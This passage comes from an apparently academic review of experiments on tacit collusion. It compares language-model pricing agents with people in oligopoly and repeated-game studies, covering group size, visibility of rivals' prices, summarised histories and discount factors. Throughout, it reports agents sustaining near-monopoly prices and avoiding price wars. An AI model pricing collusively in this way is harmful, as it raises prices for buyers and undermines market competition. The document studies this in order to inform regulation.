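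Pricing agents with a similar habit might keep prices high in a market of any size. If so, we could infer little about their ability to collude strategically from the absence of a number effect. Huynh and colleagues did not test this, because their groups always had six members. In a simulation of imitation, they varied only the size of the population from which they drew the groups. When the population was a single group of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed least. In larger populations, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. Adding agents to a population therefore doesn't test the same thing as adding competitors to a market.

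Finally, larger groups may find it harder to coordinate even when nobody gains by cheating. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of 3 to 15 GPT-4.1 agents attempted a coordination task in 7,150 experiments. Each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8 percent, similar to the effect in human groups. Going from three members to five would reduce the odds by about 15 percent. The DeepSeek agents' price index fell much more sharply, from 1.00 to 0.26, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

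Research on consensus also suggests that five agents are few enough to coordinate. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), agents saw the opinions of the others and decided which to adopt. The probability that an agent adopts an opinion is approximately

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right],$$

where $m$ is the opinion's lead over the alternative as a share of the group, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. If 60 percent of the group hold an opinion, its lead is 0.2, and an agent adopts it with probability 0.60 when $\beta=1$ and 0.82 when $\beta=3.75$. Groups reach consensus easily when $\beta$ is above 1. Below that, the time they need grows exponentially with the size of the group.

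*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examines this result and attributes the limit on group size to perception. A limit exists only if agents follow the majority less strongly as the group grows, so that $\beta$ eventually falls below 1. The paper puts the original estimate at about 50 agents for Meta's open model Llama 3 70B and roughly 1,000 or more for more capable models. If pricing agents are at all similar to these agents, five sellers should easily recognise and follow a common price, but they would have difficulty trusting one another not to undercut it.

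### How far the human number effect carries over

Among experiments with language models, only the DeepSeek experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* comes close to testing the prediction that pairs have a higher collusion index than groups of four, and its results match the prediction. If every firm charged the average price, the collusion index would be 0.91 with two agents and 0.57 with four, a difference far larger than the variation between runs.

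This is a single result for one small model, and it does not include the drop from two firms to three, which is the best-established part of the effect among people. Some other models can't show a fall as large as DeepSeek's because the collusion index cannot exceed 1. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 average 0.79, so even perfectly collusive pairs would score only 0.21 higher. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the difference could be at most 0.28.

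## What agents see of their rivals

Language model agents usually charge less when they cannot see their rivals' prices, whereas people have often competed harder when they learned more about their rivals. The two findings concern different information. In most agent markets, each agent sees every past price and its own sales and profit, while in many of the experiments with people, participants also saw how much each rival earned.

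### Four kinds of feedback

A firm that sees only its own profit has to learn by trial and error. It may notice that a price of 1.60 earned more last week than 1.70 did this week, but it can't tell whether its own price or a rival's caused the difference.

If the firm also sees total output, it can work out its best reply, because in a Cournot market with identical products, rivals affect its profit only through their combined output. It can find a single rival's output by subtracting its own from the total, but with several rivals it can tell only that somebody has produced too much, not who.

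A firm that sees each rival's action can tell which one cheated. It can also notice when a rival holds back output or raises its price, and do the same. Seeing individual actions should therefore help firms collude.

Seeing rivals' profits does little to help a firm detect undercutting if it already sees their actions, but it lets the firm rank all the firms by success. The most profitable firm has usually undercut the others, so a firm that copies it helps bring prices down.

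Even feedback about actions can make a market more competitive, because a firm can use a rival's price to calculate its own best reply. Bichler and colleagues matched conventional learning algorithms against each other in a market with identical products. Pairs that used the rival's price settled at competitive prices within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own profit took a median of about 600,000 periods to reach them.

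### Why copying the most successful firm lowers prices

Suppose two Cournot firms each have a unit cost of 10 and the market price is 30. The firm that makes 20 units earns 400, and the one that makes 10 earns 200. As long as the price is above cost, every firm earns the same margin on each unit, so the largest producer earns the most. If the other firms copy it, output rises and the price falls. Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that firms that imitate in this way, and occasionally experiment, end up producing at the level where price equals cost, even if there are only a few firms.

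The same thing happens in the logit market, although prices stop falling before they reach cost. Every firm's demand has the same denominator, so the ranking of firms by profit in a given period depends only on

$$(p_i - c)\,e^{-p_i/\mu}.$$

This expression is largest at $p = c+\mu$, which is 1.25 with the standard parameters. If all prices are above 1.25, the cheapest firm earns the most. For example, if one firm charges 1.80 and its rival charges 1.60, they earn 0.22 and 0.36 respectively, so the first firm has reason to copy its rival's price. If it does, both earn 0.27, whereas both would have earned 0.33 at 1.80.

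A market of pure imitators would end up at a price of 1.25 whatever the number of firms. This is below the Nash price and gives a price index of −0.49 with two firms and −0.11 with four. Imitators compete harder than firms that maximise their own profit because they care only about their profit relative to their rivals, so each will accept a lower profit if its rivals lose more.

### Experiments on feedback with people

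*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1999) varied what groups of four sellers knew over 40 rounds. Markets became less competitive when sellers knew more about demand and costs, and more competitive when they knew more about their rivals' outputs and profits. Some sellers copied successful rivals when they could see enough to do so, while others moved towards their best reply. If people copy partly because they can't calculate their best reply, that would explain why knowing demand and costs made markets less competitive. In the agent studies, researchers usually do not reveal the demand function, so the agents are in the position where people have most reason to copy.

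Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) included markets where firms set prices in a follow-up, *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition*. They told some firms each rival's action and profit, and told others only the average quantity or price. The firms with more information competed harder. The researchers' 1998 draft states this result specifically for Cournot markets, where firms set quantities, so the result is a less certain guide to price-setting markets like those of most agents.

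The comparison also changes two things at once, because the better informed firms saw both individual actions and profits. Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans separated the two in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment* (2002). In each group, three firms chose quantities for 100 rounds. Output per firm would be 56.25 under full collusion, 81 in the Nash equilibrium and 100 if price equaled marginal cost. Some groups saw only total output, some also saw each firm's output, and the rest also saw each firm's output and profit.

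The researchers expected each kind of feedback to encourage a different way of learning. People who see only total output can form beliefs about it and choose their best reply, which leads to the Nash output. People who see individual outputs can follow the firm whose behaviour would be best for everybody if all adopted it, which leads to collusion. People who see individual profits are encouraged to copy the highest earner, which leads to the competitive output.

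The results largely fitted these expectations. Groups that saw only the total tended towards the Nash output, and collusion became more common when people could see each firm's output. When they could also see profits, some groups approached the competitive output, but others colluded. An average over these groups would hide the split and could make it seem that showing profits simply cancelled the effect of showing output.

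Imitation may also be temporary. In the 1,200-period Cournot markets of *From Imitation to Collusion*, people saw their rivals' profits but did not know how profits arose, which should favour imitation as much as any design could. Competition still gave way to collusion, with output starting to fall after about 100 periods. The 40-round experiments stopped well before that point, so they show the early effects of this feedback but may be weak evidence of where a market ends up.

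More information about rivals' conduct does not by itself lead to much collusion. In *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020), firms that competed in several Cournot markets could exchange verifiable information about their past actions, but prices rose only slightly. Better monitoring helps firms enforce a collusive arrangement, but these firms may not have had one.

### When people see only a noisy signal

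The information was accurate in all of these experiments. Green and Porter's theory concerns firms that see only a noisy signal of their rivals' actions and so must react to some false alarms.

In *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (2009), Aoyagi and Fréchette tested how noisy information about a rival's choices affects cooperation. Pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Neither saw the other's choice. Both saw the same number, which tended to be higher when they cooperated but also contained random noise. People cooperated less as the noise increased, which is the direction theory predicts.

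A shared signal lets both players know when a punishment should begin. With separate signals, one player may see a defection while the other believes that everything is fine. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette compared shared and separate signals with perfect monitoring, keeping the payoffs the same. People managed to cooperate in all three conditions. With noisy signals they used more complex and more lenient strategies, which limited the damage from the noise.

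Leniency can greatly reduce unjustified punishment. If a signal wrongly indicates a defection one time in ten, a player who punishes every bad signal will start an unjustified punishment about every ten rounds. A player who waits for two bad signals in a row will do so only about once in 110 rounds. But waiting also lets a rival cheat once without consequences.

### Hiding prices and summarising the history

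Bichler and colleagues ran the most detailed test of feedback with language model agents. Two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash competed in the standard logit market under the P1 prompt from Fish and colleagues. In the control condition, each agent saw a list of the last 100 periods with both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. In the other three, the researchers hid the rival's price, replaced the list with a summary, or did both. Each condition had five runs with 300 decisions per agent.

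The full change of interface also made the agents return a probability distribution over 21 prices and decide only once every 50 periods. The table shows consumer surplus per 100 potential customers, which would be 71.5 at the Nash price and 32.7 at the joint-monopoly price.

| What the agents see | Price index | Average price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period-by-period history with rival's prices | 0.97 | 1.91 | 33.7 |
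| Period-by-period history without rival's prices | 0.56 | 1.73 | 49.6 |
| Summary with rival's prices | 0.53 | 1.71 | 50.7 |
| Summary without rival's prices | 0.31 | 1.61 | 59.2 |
| Full change of interface | 0.13 | 1.53 | 66.1 |

Hiding the rival's price reduces the index by 42 percent whether or not the history is summarised, and summarising the history reduces it by 45 percent whether or not the agents see the rival's price. Five runs per row are probably too few to establish that the effects are this consistent, but the results suggest that the two changes do not just remove the same information.

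The summary had a more consistent effect than hiding the rival's price. All five summary runs ended below the control runs, which ranged from 0.92 to 1.01. When the researchers hid only the rival's price, the runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, so some pairs could evidently stay close to the monopoly price without seeing each other's prices.

The form in which agents give their prices made little difference. Among agents with the full history, the index was 1.09 when they had to choose from the 21 prices and 1.07 when they had to return a distribution over them. It also stayed at about 1 when they kept each choice for 50 periods, although in theory patient firms with a discount factor of 0.95 per period can't sustain the monopoly price if they react that slowly. There is little evidence for the 50-period result, because the last 100 periods of such a run contain only two decisions per agent.

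#### What a summary leaves out

The summary has one row for each price the agent has charged. Each row gives the number of times the agent charged that price, its average sales and profit, how much the profit varied, the trend, and, if the agent may see it, the rival's average price in those periods. The agent therefore still has information about its rival, but not in chronological order.

The format of the price history affects what an agent can observe about its rival, even when the underlying prices are the same. Suppose an agent charged 1.80 in 60 periods and sees only that its rival's average price over those periods was 1.75. The rival may have charged 1.75 throughout, or it may have charged 1.80 in 50 periods and 1.50 in the other ten. Variation in the agent's profit would suggest which happened, but the agent couldn't tell when the cuts occurred or whether they followed a cut of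 its own. To punish a price cut, or to recognise a punishment, it needs to know who cut its price first.

The order of events appears to matter more than how many periods the agent sees. Agents choosing among 21 prices ended with an index of 1.13 when they saw a period-by-period history of only five periods, which is long enough to include a rival's last move and the response to it.

#### Policing or coordination

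Agents that can't see their rivals' prices could still detect a price cut from their own sales, so a failure to catch cheating probably doesn't explain why they charge less. Demand in these runs did not fluctuate, and a firm at the monopoly price loses 41 percent of its sales when its rival makes the most profitable cut. Two patient firms in this market also need to detect only a few percent of price cuts to sustain collusion.

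Visible prices may matter more because agents can match them. Two agents that can see each other's prices can settle on a common level within a few rounds, and after that neither has to change its price. The control agents repeated their previous price in 92 percent of their last 50 decisions, while agents that could not see their rivals' prices kept trying different ones. The repeat rate fell to 55 percent with both changes to the history and to 2 percent with the full change of interface.

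Agents given a summary but no rival prices moved closer to equilibrium as well as charging less on average. Lower average prices alone could have come from continued searching, without the agents getting any better at competing. In this condition, the two firms together could have gained at most 2.8 per period by switching to their best replies. In the control condition and the others with high prices, they could have gained between 13.7 and 17.8, which is about what theory gives for two firms at the monopoly price. The agents with high prices passed up a large profit by not cutting them, but this alone doesn't show whether they feared retaliation or had stopped searching.

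#### How often the agents write about rivals

Bichler and colleagues also searched the agents' notes from each decision for phrases about rivals, such as references to price wars, retaliation or undercutting. In the control condition, 98 percent of the notes contained at least one. The share was 82 percent with a summary alone and 45 percent when the researchers hid only the rival's price. With both changes, it was 6 percent for agents that chose a single price from the grid and 3 percent for agents that returned a distribution. Those agents wrote mainly about which of their own prices had worked.

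As expected, agents write less about a rival they can't see. The summary lowered prices as much as hiding the rival's price did, but with the summary, agents kept up most of their talk about rivals. Thinking about the rival, as far as it shows in the notes, is therefore not enough to keep prices high. An agent may write about its rival's likely response and still lack the record it needs to learn what that response is.

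The search counts words and does not measure intentions. The researchers read 66 randomly chosen matches, and 58 expressed the idea they were looking for.

### When only one agent is blind

Real sellers may differ in how much data they have. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* paired a DeepSeek agent that saw its rival's past prices with one that saw only its own prices, sales and profits. Across ten runs, the average price was 1.58, or 7 percent above the Nash price, compared with 22 percent when both agents saw everything. The price index fell from 0.73 to 0.23.

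The model in that study predicts this direction, because the informed firm has more reason to cheat. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the agent with full information did undercut its rival. It tested a price of 1.65 early on, found that its rival stayed at 1.60, and eventually settled at 1.55. That is close to the price that earns the most in a single period against a rival at 1.60, which is about 1.53. The informed agent earned 0.28 per period, while the blind agent earned 0.25.

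The blind agent's behaviour fits the model less well. It chose 1.60 in the second round and explained that, without data on the other seller's price, it preferred a "cautious approach" and would leave its price unchanged. It didn't respond when its rival charged more, so the rival had no reason to keep doing so. The pair never reached a collusive price, so the problem was not a failure to detect cheating.

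The experiment never made both agents blind, so it can't separate the effect of having less information from that of having different information. Blind pairs in Bichler and colleagues' study had a higher index, 0.56, but that study used a different model and prompt.

With GPT-5-mini, the same change had a similar effect on prices in percentage terms but a quite different effect on profits. Over five runs per condition, the average price fell from 2.31 to 2.09, or from 57 to 42 percent above the Nash price. Both prices are above the joint-monopoly price of 1.92, so taking information away from one agent moved the pair closer to the price a cartel would choose. If both firms charged the average price, each would earn 0.24 in the original market and 0.32 with one blind agent, and the collusion index would rise from 0.14 to 0.83. The result supports the claim that less information lowers prices,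 but not the claim that it makes collusion less profitable.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* presents its findings as experimental support for the theory behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement in that case targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic data. The DeepSeek runs fit this reading, but in them one firm lacked access to public prices, whereas a ban on sharing nonpublic data would apply to every firm that uses the software.

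### A blind agent can follow a high-priced rival

Whether a blind agent competes also depends on its rival. Bichler and colleagues examined this in the market with identical products, where the unit cost is 0.10, buyers will pay at most 0.36 and the cheapest seller serves everybody. An agent that can't see its rival's price can still tell from its own sales how the two prices compare. It sells nothing if the rival is cheaper, serves the whole market if the rival is more expensive, and serves exactly half if they charge the same.

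When both agents were blind to each other's prices, worked from summaries and decided every 25 or 50 periods, this feedback drove prices down to 0.113, leaving 95 percent of the gains from trade to buyers. Pairs that saw each other's prices period by period averaged 0.322 and left buyers only 15 percent. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the behaviour of the 25-period agents with a simple rule that keeps most of its previous plan, favours prices that recently earned money, and tends not to move above the price it currently uses most. When the rule replaced the agent in 70 simulated games, its final price was off by 0.020 on average. Two sellers that follow such a rule push each other's prices down, because every sale lost to the other makes higher prices look less profitable.

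The same kind of feedback can raise prices when a rival keeps its own price high. In one run, an agent with a full history faced an agent that saw only a summary of its own results and returned a distribution over prices. The informed agent kept its price near the top of the range for long stretches. The blind agent found that it still sold everything at higher prices and gradually raised its own. Occasionally the informed agent cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again, and the blind agent followed both moves. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, well above the competitive level, and the blind agent earned 71 percent of the profit.

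When the second agent could also see prices, the market price was 0.356, almost the monopoly level. The second agent charged 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. The first agent matched this price two thirds of the time and charged slightly less otherwise, which gave it 66 percent of the profit. Seeing prices thus let the first agent undercut by the smallest possible amount without setting off a price war.

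In another pairing, both agents returned single prices but one worked from a summary. Visibility changed how the agents split the profit much more than it changed the market price. With visible prices, the agent using the summary earned 86 percent of the profit and the market price was 0.28. When that agent could not see its rival's price, it earned 25 percent and the market price was 0.25.

Adding a third firm removed the high prices. When one informed agent competed with two agents that worked from summaries, the market price ended at 0.118 with visible prices and 0.112 with hidden ones. Apparently, prices can stay high when one agent follows a high-priced rival, but two followers undercut each other. Each of these mixed markets was run only once, so the results show that such outcomes are possible but not how often they occur.

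These results weaken the case for hiding prices as a general remedy. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give pricing agents delayed or summarised data, but warn that the effect depends on who else is in the market. Two agents that can't see each other's prices can end up pricing close to cost, but one such agent facing an expensive rival may undercut it and still earn a comfortable margin.

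### Noisy demand with visible prices

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 agents with random demand. In each period, the appeal of buying nothing, $a_0$, was −0.05, 0 or 0.05 with equal probability, and they warned the agents in the prompt that the same price might earn different profits on different days. They ran 21 games with each of two prompts, P1 and P2. Prices stayed above the Nash level, and P1 again led to higher prices than P2.

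The randomness in profits resembles Green and Porter's setting, but the experiment does not test imperfect monitoring because the agents still saw every past price. An agent that lost income could check whether its rival had cut its price. Price cuts were still certain to be detected, and no firm had a reason to punish a rival by mistake. The experiment does show that the agents' high prices survive some randomness in profits.

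The random shocks to demand were also too small to hide a large price cut. At the monopoly price, they change a firm's sales by 5 to 6 percent, while a rival's most profitable price cut would reduce sales by 41 percent. Even if Fish and colleagues had hidden rivals' prices, the shocks could have concealed a cut of only about 4 cents. A test of imperfect monitoring would have to hide those prices and make demand vary enough to conceal a cut worth making.

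### Feedback tested only on people

No published experiment seems to have tested language model agents with both hidden prices and noisy demand, so there is no agent counterpart to Aoyagi and Fréchette's shared noisy signal or the private signals of the 2019 study. The nearest machine evidence is from 2021, when Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs could learn to collude in a market adapted from Green and Porter. In that market, a low price set off a temporary price war, whether a rival or weak demand had caused it. The programs took a very long time to learn this. A language model starts with whatever it has learned about price wars and false alarms, so it might be lenient from the start, as people were, or treat every bad period as a rival's price cut.

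The studies also lack a test in which agents see only an average across firms. Such a test needs at least three firms, because in a market of two an agent can work out exactly what its rival did from the average. Huck, Normann and Oechssler gave some of their human groups only an average, and agents in groups of four or five could receive the same. Comparing them with agents that see each rival's price would show whether agents need individual prices to settle on a common one. Bichler and colleagues' summaries don't test this, because they average over time instead of across firms.

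The largest gap in the evidence is that no published study appears to compare agents that see rivals' profits with agents that don't. Agents see at most their rivals' prices in the experiments of Fish and colleagues, in those of Bichler and colleagues, and in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Among people, seeing rivals' profits made markets more competitive, at least in the short run. The agent results suggest that withholding data about competitors might protect buyers, while the human results suggest that publishing enough of it, including profits, might do so.

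Some indirect evidence suggests that agents would not rush to copy a successful rival. In Bichler and colleagues' market with identical products, an agent that sells nothing and sees that its rival's price was lower can infer that the rival took all the customers and the profit. Pairs with this information still kept their prices about 85 percent of the way from cost to the monopoly price. They may have understood that copying the winner would reduce both their profits, or they may never have made the inference, since the history did not list the rival's profit.

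## The horizon: how long agents expect to interact

The threat of a price war deters a firm only if the firm expects to still be in the market when the war starts and cares about the profit it would lose. Collusion should therefore weaken when the game is likely to end soon, and disappear when everybody knows which round is the last. People's behavior partly matches these predictions, and matches them more closely with practice. The evidence on language model agents is more limited and seems to conflict. In one study, telling agents to ignore the future brought prices down to the competitive level, but in another, telling them to prefer early profit to late profit changed nothing.

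### Five things called the horizon

The continuation probability is the chance that another round follows the current one. If an experimenter rolls a four-sided die after every round and stops on one of its faces, the probability is 3/4, and the game lasts four rounds on average. If players instead know which round is last, they have no later rounds to consider when they reach it, and backward induction predicts that they will compete from the start.

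Discounting makes later profit count for less. In theory, a discount factor of 0.75 and a continuation probability of 0.75 give players the same incentives, but Frechette and Yuksel (2016) note that in practice they create very different situations. With discounting alone, the discount factor doesn't determine how many rounds people expect to play. An experimenter can impose discounting on people by shrinking their payoffs from round to round. Studies of agents only state the discounting in the prompt, as a sentence or a number. The profits in the agent's records don't shrink, and nothing happens to an agent that ignores the instruction.

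The number of periods that researchers run determines how long players have to learn, even if it doesn't affect what they expect. *From Imitation to Collusion* would have reported fierce competition if its 1,200-period markets had stopped after 50 periods. With agents, researchers also choose the length of the visible history, which is the number of past periods in each prompt.

A short history could in principle prevent long punishments, because once a price cut drops out of the record, only the agent's notes can preserve it. This hardly matters in the logit market, where long punishments aren't needed to make undercutting unprofitable. With two firms and a discount factor of 0.95, a firm loses more from one period at the Nash price than it gains by undercutting the monopoly price. With five firms, it takes two periods to outweigh the gain. Consistent with this, Bichler and colleagues' agents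 still priced slightly above the monopoly level when they saw only five periods.

### Random and fixed endings in experiments with people

If people cooperate more when a game is likely to continue, they may be responding to the threat of retaliation, or they may simply cooperate more in longer games. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) separated these explanations in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The students played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a new partner for each game. In half of the sessions, a die decided after each round whether the game continued, with probability 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the students knew that a game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths those probabilities produce.

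The table gives the share of students who cooperated in each round, leaving out the first three games under each rule, when most of the learning took place.

| How the game ends | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After exactly 1 round | 10% | | | |
| After exactly 2 rounds | 13% | 7% | | |
| Continues with probability 1/2 | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| After exactly 4 rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
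| Continues with probability 3/4 | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

From the first round on, students cooperated more in games that ended at random, by the roll of a die, than in games with a fixed length equal to the expected length of the random ones. In the last round of a fixed four-round game, they cooperated about as rarely as in a one-round game. Overestimating the length of the random games does not explain the difference, because 93 percent of people asked in a separate test to guess the length of such a game gave the right answer or a lower one.

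Length alone also had a large effect, which theory doesn't predict. First-round cooperation was 10 percent in one-round games and 35 percent in games of exactly four rounds, although both have a known end. It was another 12 points higher with a random ending and a continuation probability of 3/4, so about two thirds of the total increase over one-round games also occurred with a fixed end.

Dal Bó tested the theory more sharply by changing the payoffs. In one version of the game, each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. In the other, they earned 75 and 45. In both versions, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 100, and the cooperator got 10. The grim-trigger condition for cooperation is a continuation probability of at least 0.54 in the first version and 0.45 in the second. When the continuation probability was 1/2, both players cooperated in 3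 percent of rounds in the first version and 19 percent in the second. The students responded to a fairly small change in payoffs as the theory predicts, but mutual cooperation was rare even above the threshold.

### The effect of the future grows with practice

Experiments before 2000 found that the continuation probability had only a small effect on cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, explain why. They pooled the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 people and about 157,000 choices, and estimated how first-round cooperation depends on the payoffs and the continuation probability. The table shows their estimates for the payoffs that Roth and Murnighan used in 1978, in one of the first such experiments.

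| Continuation probability | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time, whatever the probability of another round. As they play more games, they learn to defect when the future is short and to cooperate when it is long. Roth and Murnighan's participants played only one game under each condition. Their cooperation rate rose 17 percentage points from the lowest probability to the highest, close to the 14-point rise for first games in the newer data.

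In the pooled data, many people also failed to cooperate when they were patient enough to sustain cooperation. By the seventh game, 49 percent of people cooperated in the first round of games where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, against 14 percent in other games. Cooperation rates were high only where cooperating was worthwhile even for a player with little trust in the other. In the two-firm logit market with a discount factor of 0.95, cooperating is worthwhile if a firm believes there is at least a 5 percent chance that its rival will cooperate. Experienced people would probably collude in this market and stop if the discount factor fell to zero.

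It isn't obvious which column of the table to compare agents with. An agent starts every run with no memory of earlier runs, like a person in a first game, but it then plays for hundreds of periods, so it gets far more feedback than that person had. The table's estimates are also for the first round, while agent studies usually report the last periods of a run. Dal Bó and Fréchette found, however, that among people the effect of the continuation probability persists to the last round of a game.

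### How cooperation unravels before a known end

People who know which round is last usually cooperate for a while and defect near the end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five experiments with a total of 340 people and ran a new one. In every data set, players came to use threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until the other defects or a round chosen in advance arrives, and defects from then on.

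Backward induction suggests that players should first defect in earlier rounds as they learn. Selten and Stoecker observed this in 1986, but Andreoni and Miller found in 1993 that the first defection came later with experience. Embrey and colleagues reconcile the two results. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and as they learn not to, early defections become rarer. Among players who have settled into threshold strategies, the first defection does move earlier in every experiment. In short games this shift outweighs the drop in beginners' early defections, so average cooperation falls with experience. In games of more than eight rounds, average cooperation rises, at least for as long as the experiments lasted. Simulations based on estimates of how players learn suggest that some cooperation could survive even after long practice.

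People also cooperate more at the start of longer games with a known end. Embrey and colleagues argue that this is because a longer game makes trying to cooperate a better bet, and not, as is commonly suggested, because people find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. Each additional round adds to the possible gain, while a player whose partner defects at once loses only in the first round. When the researchers changed the number of rounds but adjusted the payoffs to keep the value of cooperation constant, first-round cooperation stayed about the same.

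To apply their argument to the logit duopoly, suppose a firm chooses between charging the Nash price throughout and charging the monopoly price until its rival undercuts it, and believes that its rival will follow one of these two plans. In a game of two rounds, starting at the monopoly price is more profitable only if the firm sees at least a 55 percent chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold falls to 25 percent with four rounds, 9 percent with ten, and 0.3 percent with 300. In a run as long as those in the agent studies, starting at the Nash price would make sense only if the firm were almost certain that its rival had reasoned back from the last round.

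The rule for ending a repeated game matters less to people who play only one such game. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, had 80 students play a single long prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs. Some knew that it would last 22 rounds, and others knew only that it would last at least 22. The rest knew that after round 22, each further round had a fixed probability of being played, which was 1/6 for some students and 5/6 for others.

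| What the players knew about the end | Cooperation in rounds 1 to 22 |
|---|---|
| Exactly 22 rounds | 42% |
| At least 22 rounds | 51% |
| At least 22, then probability 1/6 | 60% |
| At least 22, then probability 5/6 | 61% |

Theory allows cooperation in the last case and rules it out in the case above it, yet the two rates are almost identical. None of the differences is statistically significant, but each condition had only ten pairs, some of which cooperated nearly always and others hardly at all, so a real difference of 20 points could easily go undetected. Cooperation did drop significantly in the last three rounds when players knew when the game would end, but not in the other conditions. Dal Bó and Fréchette consider the comparison uninformative about what people do once they understand the game, because nobody played it twice. They cite a study of trust games by Engle-Warnick and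 Slonim in which random endings led to more trust than fixed ones only in the last ten of 50 games.

### Discounting in a duopoly game with people

Feinberg and Husted (1993) ran the human experiment closest to the prompts used in the agent studies. They presented a prisoner's dilemma to participants as a duopoly. The game ended at random, and payoffs also shrank by a fixed percentage after every round. The percentage differed between groups, so the researchers could vary patience while keeping the chance of another round the same.

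Participants whose payoffs shrank more slowly colluded slightly more. They earned far less than they would have with full cooperation, even though the researchers had written the instructions to make cooperation easy. Dal Bó objects that the payments were low and that the basic payoffs differed between treatments. The direction of the effect fits the later work on continuation probabilities, but its size is weak evidence of how strongly experienced players respond to discounting.

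### Stating a discount factor in the prompt

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested the effect of patience by varying the discount factor in the prompt. Each agent in the logit market had to maximise its discounted profit, using a factor of either 0.95 or 0. An agent with a factor of 0 should maximise only its profit in the current period. The researchers ran each pairing ten times with the small DeepSeek model and five times with GPT-5-mini.

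| Discount factors | DeepSeek: price | DeepSeek: price index | GPT-5-mini: price | GPT-5-mini: price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 1.80 | 0.73 | 2.31 | 1.86 |
| 0.95 and 0 | 1.62 | 0.32 | 2.00 | 1.16 |
| 0 and 0 | 1.47 | 0.00 | 1.05 | −0.94 |

The DeepSeek results fit the theory very closely. Pairs told to ignore the future charged the Nash price, even though they did not know the demand function, and their prices varied by only about a cent between runs. The same model could therefore find the competitive price when the prompt gave it a reason to, so inability to find it is unlikely to explain the patient pairs' high prices. One patient agent wrote that a factor of 0.95 "stresses future gains".

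However, the experiment tested only two discount factors, 0 and 0.95. Prices differed between them, but the experiment does not show whether prices respond to patience in between. Two firms in this market can sustain the monopoly price with any factor above 0.39, so agents that understood the incentives would behave similarly at 0.6 and 0.95. Agents that simply treated a larger number as encouragement to charge more would set higher prices at 0.95. The experiment also does not show whether an agent would react to a real chance that the game might end.

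#### A patient agent with an impatient rival

The mixed DeepSeek pair charged an average of 1.62. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* attributes this to weakened collusion. In its account, the impatient agent has no reason to keep its price high, so the patient one gains less from cooperating. But a patient firm can profitably raise its price above the Nash level even against a rival that never colludes.

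Suppose the patient firm keeps its price at 1.64. A rival that cares only about today's profit will charge about 1.55, which is above the Nash price, because its most profitable price rises when its competitor charges more. The patient firm then earns 0.237, compared with 0.223 if both charge the Nash price, and no other fixed price would earn it more against such a rival. This outcome doesn't depend on threats from the patient firm or patience from its rival.

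The agents' prices were close to this. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the patient agent settled at about 1.65 and the impatient one at about 1.60. At these prices the patient agent earned 0.26 per period and the impatient one 0.30. The impatient agent could have earned about 1 percent more by charging 1.55. The patient agent's notes mention avoiding price wars, so it may have been trying to collude, but its price would have been sensible even if it wasn't.

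The researchers suggest that markets in which firms differ in patience may have some protection against tacit collusion. A pair with one patient and one impatient agent does charge less than two patient agents, but part of its remaining markup over the Nash price may come from ordinary price leadership, which a ban on collusion would not prevent.

#### Why GPT-5-mini's low price is not myopia

Two GPT-5-mini agents with a discount factor of 0 charged 1.05, just above the cost of 1. The researchers describe this as a more extreme version of DeepSeek's pattern, but it is a different kind of behavior, because a firm that values only current profit has no reason to charge so little.

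In the logit market, a firm's most profitable price for a single period is never below 1.25, whatever its rival charges. Against a rival at 1.05, it is about 1.33. An agent that raised its price to that level while its rival stayed at 1.05 would have earned 0.079 in that period, more than three times the 0.023 it did earn. If both had charged the Nash price, each would have earned ten times what it did. An impatient firm should take such a gain immediately, but these pairs played for an average of 419 periods without doing so.

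The agents with a factor of 0 also failed to maximise current profit when they faced a patient rival, but this time they priced far above the short-run optimum instead of far below it. The mixed pairs settled at an average price of 2.00, and their two prices never differed by more than 5 percent in the last 100 periods, so the impatient agent was therefore charging about 2.00 as well. It could have raised its profit for the period by about 30 percent by cutting its price to 1.69.

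GPT-5-mini may have treated a discount factor of 0 as a signal to compete as hard as possible. When a prompt told two patient agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, they charged 1.04, practically the same as the two impatient agents without that prompt. The model may instead have fallen back on the textbook result for identical products, a price equal to cost, although the products here differ. Neither explanation accounts for the mixed pairs unless the agents also tended to stay close to their rival's price.

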